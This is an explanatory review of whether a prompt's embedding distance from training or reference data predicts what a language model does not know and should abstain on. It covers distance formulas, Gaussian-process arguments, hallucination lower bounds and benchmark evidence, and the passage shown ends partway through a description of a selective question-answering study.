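# Whether distance from training data tracks what a language model does not know

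## Distance, training data and knowledge: what is being compared

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another, using patterns from a very large body of training text. They answer many factual questions correctly, but they also produce hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are factually wrong. The wording of a hallucination often gives no hint of the error. One remedy is abstention, in which the system declines to answer. The system can use distance to decide when to abstain. It turns the prompt into a vector of numbers, measures how far that vector lies from the vectors of texts that represent the training data, and declines if the distance is too large. This approach assumes that the model lacks the knowledge to answer unfamiliar prompts.

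Two prompts show where the assumption can fail. The first, from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025), is "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". Its wording is very ordinary, and only the name distinguishes it from "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model with no information about Johnston may still complete the sentence, for example with "Portland". For the second, suppose a user types "yo wot metropolis does the baguette republic run its govt from, 1 word". Hardly any text looks like that, yet a current model will very probably reply "Paris".

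| | The model has the answer | The model lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Near the reference texts | "Barack Obama was born in the city of" | "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" (familiar but unknown) |
| Far from the reference texts | The slang question about France's capital (novel but known) | Johnston's birthplace, asked in the same slang |

A system that abstains at large distances handles the Obama prompt and the slang question about Johnston correctly. But it withholds a correct answer about the capital of France, which is a false alarm, and gives the wrong answer "Portland" to the plain Johnston prompt, which is a miss.

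Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, describe the same pair of errors for image classifiers. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source or population than the training data. Guérin and colleagues contrast this with the model's scope, the set of inputs on which the model is right:

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

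A model's scope, the set of inputs it answers correctly, only partly overlaps with its training distribution. A network that classified 93.7% of a set of photographs correctly still got 80.4% right after the researchers brightened them by a factor of two, so a monitor that rejected all the brightened pictures would mostly reject correct answers. Such false alarms make a system less available, while missed errors make it less safe. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on vision-based landing, repeats the conclusion that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is at best a rough proxy for model errors.

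If an image classifier can only output "cat" or "dog", rejecting a picture of a frog is never a mistake, because neither label is right. A language model has no fixed list of outputs, so rejecting a strange prompt can be a mistake, since the model might have answered it correctly.

Strange wording does lower accuracy. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, put single-character typos into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9%; with typos in 75% of the words, it was still 68.8%. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B lost more, falling from 66.7% to 51.0% at the 5% level. So the cell for novel but known questions holds many questions, though fewer than the models answer correctly in plain wording.

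### From a text to a distance

An embedding is the vector of numbers by which a model represents a piece of text. Inside a transformer, the design that nearly all language models share, every token has a vector at every layer of the network; in Llama 3.1 8B that vector has 4,096 numbers. To get one vector for a whole text, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, average the final-layer vectors:

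$$z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i$$

where L is the number of tokens and h_i the final-layer vector of token i. Other researchers choose differently. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, use the vector of a single marker token at the start of the text. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, compute a distance for every generated token and average only afterwards.

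The Johnston prompt may look ordinary after averaging because six of its eight words also appear in the Obama prompt. But the name influences the vectors of the words after it, and Cheang and colleagues found that obscure names tend to have a weaker internal representation than famous ones. Placing this prompt in the "near" row is therefore a plausible guess that depends on the embedding.

A distance score is a number for how far a text's embedding lies from the embeddings of a reference set, the texts from which one measures. The standard choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which treats the reference embeddings as one bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud with centre μ and covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much the cloud varies in each direction and how the directions vary together:

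$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, rewrite this as a sum over the cloud's own axes. On each axis, one squares the text's offset from the centre and divides by the variance of the reference embeddings along that axis. A step counts for little where the reference texts vary widely and for a lot where they hardly vary. (Strictly, the distance is the square root of this quantity. The machine-learning papers leave the root off, which changes no ranking.)

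The sum also explains a weakness. When the 2021 paper compared two similar collections of small photographs, the 120 axes with the greatest variance separated the unfamiliar pictures from the familiar ones. On the remaining axes the two groups looked alike, but those axes contributed so much to the total that they drowned the difference. The paper's remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a second, broader cloud:

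$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)$$

The relative distance subtracts MD₀, which is calculated from the centre and covariance of a background set, from the plain distance. A positive value means that a text lies farther from the reference cloud than from the background cloud, after each distance is scaled by its own cloud's spread. Where the two clouds have the same shape, their contributions cancel. For text, Ren and colleagues (2022) used C4, a large collection of English web pages, as the background and found that the relative distance usually recognised foreign datasets better than the plain distance.

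Nearest-neighbour distance does without a cloud altogether. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) rescales every embedding to length 1 and takes the distance from the new one to its k-th closest neighbour in the reference set:

$$D_k(z) = \lVert \hat z - \hat z_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

where the hats mark the rescaled vectors. This avoids the assumption of a bell-shaped cloud, which real embeddings can badly violate: Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found strong variation in the lengths of embeddings across image models, and showed that rescaling them to length 1 improves the Mahalanobis distance too.

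A two-dimensional example shows how much the scores depend on the formula. The reference set has four texts, with embeddings (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Their centre is (0, 0), their variance is 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the two directions are uncorrelated. The background set has the same centre, with variance 36 horizontally and 1 vertically. The table gives the scores of three new texts with k = 1 and without rescaling, which keeps the arithmetic easy to follow.

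| New text | Ordinary distance from centre | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (6, 0) | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3.16 |
| B, at (0, 3) | 3 | 9 | 0 | 3.61 |
| C, at (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

These distance measures give different results for A, B and C before anyone has asked the model a question. A is the outlier by ordinary distance. B is the outlier by Mahalanobis distance, since 6²/9 is 4 for A and 3²/1 is 9 for B. Subtracting the background distance (6²/36 = 1 for A, 3²/1 = 9 for B) leaves 3 for A and 0 for B, so A is the outlier again. B drops to zero because it is just as unusual among texts in general as it is among the reference texts. C scores zero on both Mahalanobis measures because it sits exactly at the centre, but no reference text is near it, and its nearest neighbour is as far away as A's.

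### Far from which texts?

"Distance from the training data" is also ambiguous. Strictly, the training data is the pretraining corpus, the vast collection of text on which the model first learned to predict tokens and from which most of its factual knowledge comes. Many models are then fine-tuned, or trained further, on a much smaller set of examples for a particular task. Researchers may measure distance from that smaller set instead, or from a stand-in sample that was never part of the model's training.

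The assumption that a model knows less about unfamiliar inputs makes most sense when unfamiliarity means distance from the pretraining corpus, but researchers can rarely measure that distance. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software toolkit for estimating the uncertainty of language models, lists the need for training data as the main drawback of distance methods, because they use that data to compute the centre and the covariance. Vazhentsev and colleagues note that the training data for general-purpose models is extremely large and usually not public. Developers seldom publish the mean and covariance of its embeddings either.

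Papers differ in what they use in place of the training data. In their summarisation experiments, Ren and colleagues fitted the reference cloud to 10,000 BBC news articles and summaries from the fine-tuning set. Uppaal and colleagues state in a footnote that "in-distribution" refers to the downstream dataset of interest, not the pretraining data, so a text can count as out-of-distribution in their tests even if the model saw thousands like it in pretraining. Vazhentsev and colleagues build the cloud only from the model's own responses that met a standard of correctness because, they argue, a model would perform unevenly on its pretraining data even if that data were available. This is sensible engineering, but the resulting number measures distance from the model's past successes on a chosen task, so a good result is weak evidence about distance from training data.

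The choice of reference set can move a prompt from one row of the two-by-two table to the other without any change in the model. The slang prompt about France is far from a set of tidy encyclopedia questions, but it may be unremarkable compared with a web crawl full of forum posts and chat logs. A false alarm on this prompt could therefore occur because the reference set represents the training data poorly, in which case it would not be evidence against the underlying assumption.

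Suresh and colleagues found it hard to say what is truly out-of-distribution for a massively pretrained model, so they first trained a small one. They trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of simple machine-written stories that they expected to contain no typos, and then fed it misspelt text. "Far from the training data" has a clear meaning in that setting, but researchers studying commercial models nearly always have to infer distance from a proxy.

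### What it takes to know a fact

Knowledge also needs a careful definition. *Inside-Out* (2025) states that research on the factual knowledge of language models has mostly relied on intuition, without clearly defining knowledge. It proposes a definition based on how a model ranks all the plausible answers to a question. Most other definitions are based on whether the model produces the right answer, and they differ in how many wordings of the question it must answer correctly.

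*Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) uses a lenient definition, under which a fact is inside the boundary if the model answers correctly under at least one wording. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, defines both a lenient and a strict boundary. The lenient one, the parametric boundary, contains what at least one possible wording can elicit from the model. The strict one, the outward boundary, contains only what the model gets right under all the wordings that someone has actually tried. Knowledge that is inside the first boundary but outside the second is called "prompt-sensitive". If the opening of an encyclopedia article about Johnston led a model to the right city and the plain prompt did not, her birthplace would be prompt-sensitive knowledge for that model.

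Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, made a similar distinction testable. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, sampling eight responses to each question. A model "encodes" a fact if most of its gradable responses are correct in at least one of two tasks that supply the original passage up to the point where the answer would appear. It "knows" the fact only if most of its gradable responses are correct on each of four ordinary questions, two in each direction. For the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, questions in one direction ask where Oasis first played, and questions in the other ask who first played there.

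When deciding whether a system should answer, it is best to define knowledge by behaviour. A model knows a fact if it can reliably give the correct answer across reasonable wordings of the question. The knowledge boundary then separates the questions a given model can answer correctly from those it cannot. This definition is stricter than the one-wording rule, which would count a single lucky phrasing. It is looser than the test of Calderon and colleagues because it treats where Oasis first played and who first played at the Boardwalk as different questions.

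How much the wording clause matters depends on which wordings count as reasonable. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to the source text with natural rephrasings and found no significant effect in 104 statistical tests. When Suresh and colleagues added typos, every tested model's score fell by several points or more. Ordinary rewording seems to do little harm and damaged text much more, but a distance score may react to both.

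### Unusual, wrong, or unknown

Discussions of this subject often mix up three questions: whether the input is unusual, whether the answer is wrong, and whether the model lacks the fact. Each question needs its own correct labels, and a score can do well on one question and badly on another.

The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Its meaning depends on what counts as a positive. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, count errors as positives, so their AUROC is the probability that an error gets a higher uncertainty score than a non-error. Uppaal and colleagues count texts from a foreign dataset as positives. Their scores of 1.000 on several pairs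 of datasets mean that distance perfectly separated, for example, newsgroup posts from film-review sentences. These scores don't measure whether a model would answer anything correctly.

Selective prediction means answering only when a confidence score passes a threshold. Uppaal and colleagues explain that researchers working on OOD detection conventionally set the threshold so that a high share of in-distribution texts, such as 95%, passes. The remaining 5% are rejected whether or not the model would have answered them well. A risk-coverage curve shows the trade-off, across all thresholds, between coverage, which is the share of questions the system answers, and risk, which is the error rate among those answers. Some papers plot the average quality of the remaining answers against the share rejected, which gives the same information with both axes reversed. Agnimo and colleagues condense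 that curve into one number, the prediction–rejection ratio, which is 0 for rejecting at random and 1 for always rejecting the worst answers first.

As an invented example for the two-by-two table, suppose a test has 100 near questions and 100 far ones, and the model gets 10 of the near questions and 60 of the far ones wrong. A score with only two values, near and far, has an AUROC of 1.0 for detecting far questions. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers is about 0.77, counting ties as half, because 86% of the wrong answers are far, but so are 31% of the right ones. If the system answers only the near questions, coverage falls to 50% and risk drops from 35% to 10%, but the system also withholds 40 correct answers. If the same 70 errors were split evenly, 35 in each group, the score would still detect far questions perfectly, but its AUROC for wrong answers would be 0.5, and abstaining on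 far questions would leave the risk at 35%. The usefulness of distance therefore depends on how many questions fall into each cell of the table, which has to be measured.

Distance can fail even to show whether an input is unusual. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such methods detect whether an input produces features far from those seen in training, and an input from an entirely new source may not produce such features. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Telling the three classes apart had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so dogs and cats overlapped in the network's embeddings, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. An obscure name in a stock question could go undetected in the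 same way if the embedding mostly reflects the kind of question.

Wrong answers can have causes other than novelty. *LM-Polygraph* notes that distance methods cannot detect ambiguous questions from a familiar domain. A right answer is also weak evidence of knowledge, because a model that lacks the fact could still answer "Portland" correctly by luck.

Language models often fail to recall facts they have stored. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, frontier models when Calderon and colleagues tested them, encoded 95–98% of the facts in the benchmark, but failed the stricter test of knowing on roughly a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer without intermediate reasoning. Failures were most common for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed, but it directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the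 least-viewed pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-viewed. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that such models had encoded but could not recall directly. The benchmark's facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in pretraining, so the share of absent facts is probably higher for someone like Johnston. Still, a distance score that flagged every failure on this benchmark would have detected wrong answers, mostly about facts the model had stored.

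## Theoretical arguments for and against distance as a sign of ignorance

The idea that ignorance grows with distance has its clearest form in a statistical method called the Gaussian process. The method predicts a quantity at new inputs from its known values at other inputs, and gives every prediction a variance, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. With a single known example, free of measurement error, the variance at distance d from that example is

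$$u(d) = 1 - e^{-d^2}$$

This formula assumes the usual bell-shaped similarity function, with d in units of a length scale that the user chooses. The variance is 0 at the example, 0.63 one unit away and 0.98 two units away, then levels off at 1, its value before any data. More examples complicate the formula, but the variance still rises towards 1 as an input moves away from all of them.

### The case for distance

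Ordinary neural networks lack this property. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) argued in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* that networks need it. One of their examples is a chatbot for weather questions that sorts each message into one of a fixed list of requests, although users can type anything. A standard classifier's confidence depends on how far the message's embedding lies from the decision boundary, the surface where two labels are equally likely. A message about football can land far from every training example and from the boundary, in which case the network will label it with high confidence.

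The training data contain nothing about messages outside the weather domain, so Liu and colleagues plan for the worst. They imagine an opponent who picks the true labels outside the domain so as to damage the model's score as much as possible. The score here is one that rewards honest probabilities, such as the Brier score, the squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the outcome. The best defence is a mixture:

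$$p(y \mid x) = p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x)\,P(\text{in}) + \frac{1}{K}\bigl(1 - P(\text{in})\bigr)$$

Here p_in is the network's usual prediction, P(in) is the probability that the input x belongs to the domain, and K is the number of labels. Suppose there are four labels and the network would normally give the most likely one a probability of 90%. That probability stays at 90% if the input certainly belongs to the domain, drops to 38% if P(in) is 20%, and drops to 25%, the same as a random guess, if P(in) is zero. A network that follows this rule has to estimate P(in), and Liu and colleagues argue that this requires a good measure of how far an input lies from the training data. They call this distance awareness and describe it as necessary for high-quality uncertainty estimates.

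Their own method, SNGP, gives a network distance awareness through two changes. An approximate Gaussian process replaces the output layer, and a limit on the weights of the earlier layers helps to keep distances between embeddings roughly in line with distances between inputs:

$$L_1\,\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert \;\le\; \lVert h(x_1) - h(x_2)\rVert \;\le\; L_2\,\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert$$

The left inequality stops the network from merging inputs that differ in meaning, and the right one stops it from exaggerating trivial differences. On a test of sorting users' requests, some of which fit none of the supported categories, SNGP performed about as well as an ensemble of several separately trained networks, with only the computation needed to run one. This is good evidence for distance as a sign of ignorance in classifiers with a fixed list of labels.

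The argument supports distance in general more than it supports any particular formula. Liu and colleagues formally define distance from the training data as the average squared distance to all the training examples. By that definition, the empty centre point C in the earlier two-dimensional example scores 10 and each of the four reference texts scores 20, so C counts as closer to the data than the reference texts do. In contrast, a Gaussian process with a length scale of 1 would give C a variance close to 1 and the reference texts a variance of 0.

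Later versions of the idea also give distance less of the work. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a follow-up on SNGP, treats distance from the data and distance from the decision boundary as equally important. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, applies the approach to language models and adds a third ingredient. The method lists the training examples from nearest to farthest and counts how many in a row the model labelled correctly and with the same label as the new input. With q for that count, d for closeness on a scale from 0 to 1, and z for the network's raw score for each label, the confidence in label i is

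$$\frac{(2+q)^{\,d\,z_i}}{\sum_c (2+q)^{\,d\,z_c}}$$

If two labels have raw scores of 2 and 0, an input with d = 1 gets a confidence of 99.99% when q is 98, but only 90% when q is 1. If the input lies farther out than anything in the labelled data, d is 0 and the confidence is 50% whatever the other numbers are, as in the worst-case rule. Schmaltz uses the count q to check whether the neighbours' answers were correct and in agreement, whereas using distance alone means assuming they were.

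### The hidden premise

A Gaussian process has low variance near its data because the user has assumed that nearby inputs have related answers. Before any data arrive, the assumed correlation between the answers at two inputs is 0.61 at one unit of distance and 0.14 at two. In ordinary regression, the variance formula uses the positions of the inputs but not their answers, so with a fixed length scale the variance would be just as low if the true answers varied wildly between neighbours.

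When practitioners fit the length scale to data whose answers vary wildly between nearby inputs, the scale shrinks until every new input counts as far from all the training data. This stops the process from being overconfident, but distance then no longer separates one new input from another.

The premise is reasonable for the weather chatbot, since two messages with nearly the same meaning are usually the same request. Liu and colleagues ask for a "meaningful" distance and suggest using similarity of meaning for text. But questions with similar meanings can have unrelated answers. "What is the capital of France?" is very close to "What is the capital of Germany?", and knowing that the first answer is Paris doesn't help with the second.

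The claim that distant inputs are unknown also assumes that a model can reach an answer only through nearby training examples. The worst-case rule includes this assumption because its imagined opponent can choose any labels outside the domain. This assumption is harmless for football messages sent to a weather bot, since none of the bot's labels fits them. But a question put to a language model has an answer fixed by the world, and that answer may follow rules the model learned elsewhere in its training data.

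### Birthdays and other arbitrary facts

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied facts that nearby training examples do not help a model to judge. They call a fact arbitrary if nobody could work out from the training data whether it is true. Their example is a sentence about who ate what for lunch, where, when and why. A systematic fact, such as 572 < 120523, follows from a rule that a model can learn.

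They proved a lower limit on how often a base model (one that has had only pretraining) generates false statements of the arbitrary kind, provided the model is calibrated. A model is calibrated in this sense if the pieces of information it generates with a given probability occur, on average, with that same probability in real text.

The proof starts from an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the facts in a sample turned up exactly once, then roughly a fifth of the next batch will be facts that have not turned up before. A calibrated model must therefore give about a fifth of its probability to unseen statements. It cannot tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that fifth goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets,

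$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of training documents and MF, the "monofact" rate, is the number of facts that appear in exactly one of them, divided by n.

Kalai and Vempala's result requires that the documents be independent draws from an unchanging source, and that each contain at most one arbitrary fact and no errors. False statements must greatly outnumber true ones, and the model must generate text freely, without a prompt. The result also requires that, after training, no unseen statement is more likely to be true than any other, though Kalai and Vempala also prove versions that relax this condition.

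Birthdays, the popular illustration of this result, fit the 2023 formula badly. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is uninformative unless more than 82% of the data are one-offs. The formula suits lunches better because the wrong combinations vastly outnumber the right ones.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, repaired this and added prompts and the reply "I don't know". In their model each prompt has one correct answer, which chance picks independently of every other prompt. A training example pairs a prompt with either its answer or "I don't know", and the latter never counts as an error. A singleton is a prompt that the data answer exactly once, and the singleton rate sr is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples N. For any learning algorithm, again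 with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has and δ measures miscalibration.

Suppose a model trains on 100 million answered birthday questions. Of these, 80 million are about two million well-known people, with 40 questions each, and the other 20 million are each about a person who comes up only once. The singleton rate is therefore 20%. The second term is 2/364, about 0.5%, and the third is about 1.5%, so a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18% of new birthday questions wrong. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can come close to this limit; in this example, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%.

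Kalai and Vempala construct a calibrated model that memorises every fact in its training data, including those that appear only once, and guesses at random about the rest. Its errors can therefore all be about people who never appeared in the data. The number of singletons serves only to estimate how much the training data left out, and does not imply that models fail to learn those facts.

The bound also doesn't rule out a model that abstains. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors in the birthday example, but its δ would be 1, because the training data always contain an answer. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual pretraining objective pushes δ towards zero. A perfectly calibrated base model therefore can't avoid these errors, but a system could avoid them by looking up answers in a fixed database and declining to answer when it found none.

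In the theorem, the new questions come from the same distribution as the training questions, so there are no out-of-distribution questions for an OOD detector to find. The model still gets at least 18% of the new questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues list out-of-distribution prompts as a separate source of error. Their example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which a model may answer wrongly because it resembles a more common question with a different answer.

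A distance score could still work for birthdays if it detected whether the exact person had appeared in training. It would have to count only exact matches, because training a model on Brenda Johnson's birthday a thousand times doesn't help it answer a question about Brenda Johnston's. A score that rises smoothly with distance will be nearly the same for both women. A threshold strict enough to separate them would probably also reject a reworded question about Johnson.

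A weaker argument for distance remains. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom err on facts that appear in a great many documents, such as Einstein's birthday. If embeddings of much-discussed people lay closer to the reference set than embeddings of obscure ones, distance would track knowledge through exposure (how often the fact or name occurs in the corpus), without depending on neighbours' answers. Whether embeddings behave this way is an empirical question that the theory does not address.

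It is also uncertain how far the bound applies to real models. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), an empirical study, found that the weights of monofacts and miscalibration in the relationship varied considerably with the model's type and capacity and with the data, so it relies only on the qualitative pattern. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the 2023 bound, which makes weaker assumptions about the unseen facts, becomes vacuous when the corpus is large relative to the number of unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why models invent book and article references. Most real references appear many times in the training data, so there is no statistical need for models to invent any. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause. If that is right, models can also lack facts that their training data repeated.

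After pretraining, developers could in principle train a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give "I don't know" no credit, so a guess never scores worse than abstaining. They propose that every question include a confidence target t, with one point for a right answer, none for abstaining, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. With t at 0.9, the penalty is nine points, and answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 90%. That chance is 1 in 365 for the birthday of someone who doesn't appear in the training data, however ordinary the question looks, and close to 1 for the slang question about France's capital. Under such a rule, distance is useful only to the extent that it helps estimate that chance.

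### When the embedding leaves out the difference

Distance can also fail because the embedding does not contain the difference one wants to measure. Li and colleagues divide this into two problems, one of which is overlap. For example, the Mahalanobis distance barely detected the dog pictures (AUROC 0.537) because the network's features put dogs almost exactly where the cats are. A better distance formula would therefore have helped little.

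To find out how common overlap is, Li and colleagues took four image networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and collected their embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. They then trained a simple linear classifier, the "oracle", to separate the two groups. Unlike a real detector, the oracle was trained on the unfamiliar pictures. Even so, it could not cleanly separate the harder sets, and Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible for any method based on those embeddings.

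"Irreducible" is a little strong, because the oracle draws a flat boundary and the Mahalanobis distance draws a curved one, so a distance score could in principle find a difference that the oracle misses. In the paper's tests of larger models, however, the best of six detection methods consistently did worse than the oracle. Performance improved only slowly with model size, and a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data still had more than 5% irreducible error at telling ImageNet pictures from similar pictures of other things.

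The other problem is that irrelevant dimensions can hide a difference that the embedding does contain. In an idealised case, embeddings have 4,096 independent dimensions, each scaled to have variance 1 among the reference texts. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a reference text then averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. If an unfamiliar text is off by three standard deviations on five dimensions and ordinary on the rest, this adds 45 to its squared distance, or half a standard deviation, and the AUROC is about 0.64. With those five dimensions alone, the AUROC would be above 0.99.

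Li and colleagues measured the same effect in real networks. When they used the unfamiliar pictures to choose the most useful 32 to 256 dimensions for the Mahalanobis distance, its AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But dimensions that suited one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others, and a developer doesn't know in advance which kind of unfamiliar input will arrive. The relative Mahalanobis distance, which is meant to cancel irrelevant dimensions, helped one family of networks but brought little or no gain for the more accurate transformer-based ones.

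They also object to the statistical reasoning behind distance awareness. Uncertainty about a model's parameters shrinks as familiar data accumulate, so with unlimited familiar data it would vanish, leaving the model certain even about unfamiliar inputs. In an experiment with three image classes, a network with a probabilistic final layer became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs as its training set grew. The objection does not apply to an exact Gaussian process of the kind described above, because its variance far from the data stays near 1 however many familiar examples it receives. SNGP is more vulnerable to it because it approximates the process with a fixed number of random features, and the variance in such an approximation can shrink even far from the data.

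These experiments used images, and some of their lessons carry over to text better than others. A small difference can get lost in any embedding with thousands of dimensions, because the effect is a matter of arithmetic. Overlap depends on what the training rewarded. Fine-tuning a classifier to sort questions by topic does not reward it for keeping names apart, just as the picture network was not rewarded for keeping dogs apart from cats. Pretraining on text does reward a model for telling names apart, since different names are followed by different text, so overlap should be less severe in a pretrained language model. That reward is small for names that hardly ever occurred in the training data, so they may still overlap.

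Li and colleagues ran one check on text, but it measured how uncertain a model was about its label and did not involve distance. They used BART, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar examples also accepted more than 92% of the examples from each of two other datasets, which they count as a failure of detection. But one of those datasets, SNLI, poses the same task with the same three labels, so accepting its examples may have been right if the goal is correct answers.

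### Answers that need not have been seen

A model can know the answer to a question far from its training data if the facts are systematic, just as it can lack the answer to a nearby question if they are arbitrary. Suppose the training data are 1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 → 6, 4 → 8 and 5 → 10, and the new input is 1,000. A Gaussian process with the bell-shaped similarity function falls back on its starting guess, normally 0, with maximum variance. A model that has learned to double its input outputs 2,000. The new input is equally far from the data for both, but the Gaussian process does not have the answer because it relies on nearby examples.

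Language models can show both behaviours, sometimes on the same question. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. Assuming that the two models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to a model unsuited to the task and less to the strangeness of the prompt. A distance score computed from the prompt with a separate embedding model would be the same for both models.

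Research mathematics supplies a stronger case. The best possible methods for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers take roughly n^ω arithmetic operations, where ω is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that ω is at most about 2.81, and decades of refinements lowered that bound to 2.371177, as *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) recounts. ω cannot be below 2, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that ω is at most 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes a second proof, released by OpenAI on 24 November, that ω is exactly 9/4. OpenAI formalised that value in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

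The question had been in textbooks and papers for decades, so it was close to the training data by any reasonable measure, but no corpus contained the answer. Nearby texts were misleading because they gave an upper limit of about 2.37 and a widely shared guess of 2. Someone who assumed that a model can only return what its training data contain would have expected it to repeat one of those numbers.

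The corpus did contain many of the ingredients. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of OpenAI's October release, the proof of the upper limit combined new inequalities with several known tools, including Strassen's "asymptotic spectrum", a framework for comparing the difficulty of problems like this one. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, then gave their own version of the argument and extended it from the complex numbers to every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The answer could therefore be derived from existing texts, even though none of them stated it.

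This example is limited evidence about distance. The question was so familiar that a distance rule would have let it through, so there was no false alarm. One successful proof also does not show that the model knows a fact in the sense of answering reliably across wordings. The example still undermines the inference from "the answer is absent from the training data" to "the model cannot give it", and even a perfect measure of distance from the training data would depend on that inference.

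Kalai and Vempala raised the underlying difficulty in 2023. They compared a made-up book title with the inequality 17 < 124398 and asked what the difference is if nobody has ever written down either. People know that they may produce new inequalities, provided these are correct, but may not make up new titles for existing books. Unfamiliarity is therefore a good reason to abstain from giving a title, but hardly a reason to abstain from stating an inequality. They thought that language models might learn to represent this distinction, but a distance score has no term for it.

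## Benchmark studies of distance scores and answer quality

Researchers have to measure how often unfamiliar questions and wrong answers coincide, because theory cannot settle it. They ask a model questions with known answers, compute a distance score for each question, and check whether the questions it gets wrong have higher scores. Many papers on OOD detection skip the last step and report only how well a score distinguishes one dataset from another. The studies that did check the answers broadly agree that distance often separates a kind of text the model handles well from a kind it handles badly, but gives much less information about which answers within the same kind are wrong.

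### Predicting the source and predicting the error

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) ran an early test in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained BERT, a language model that is tiny by current standards, on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The model answers by picking out a stretch of words from the passage. Half the questions in each test came from SQuAD and half from one of five other collections, such as trivia questions paired with web snippets or questions about news articles. BERT got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, but its accuracy on the other collections ranged from 18% to 48% and averaged 39%.

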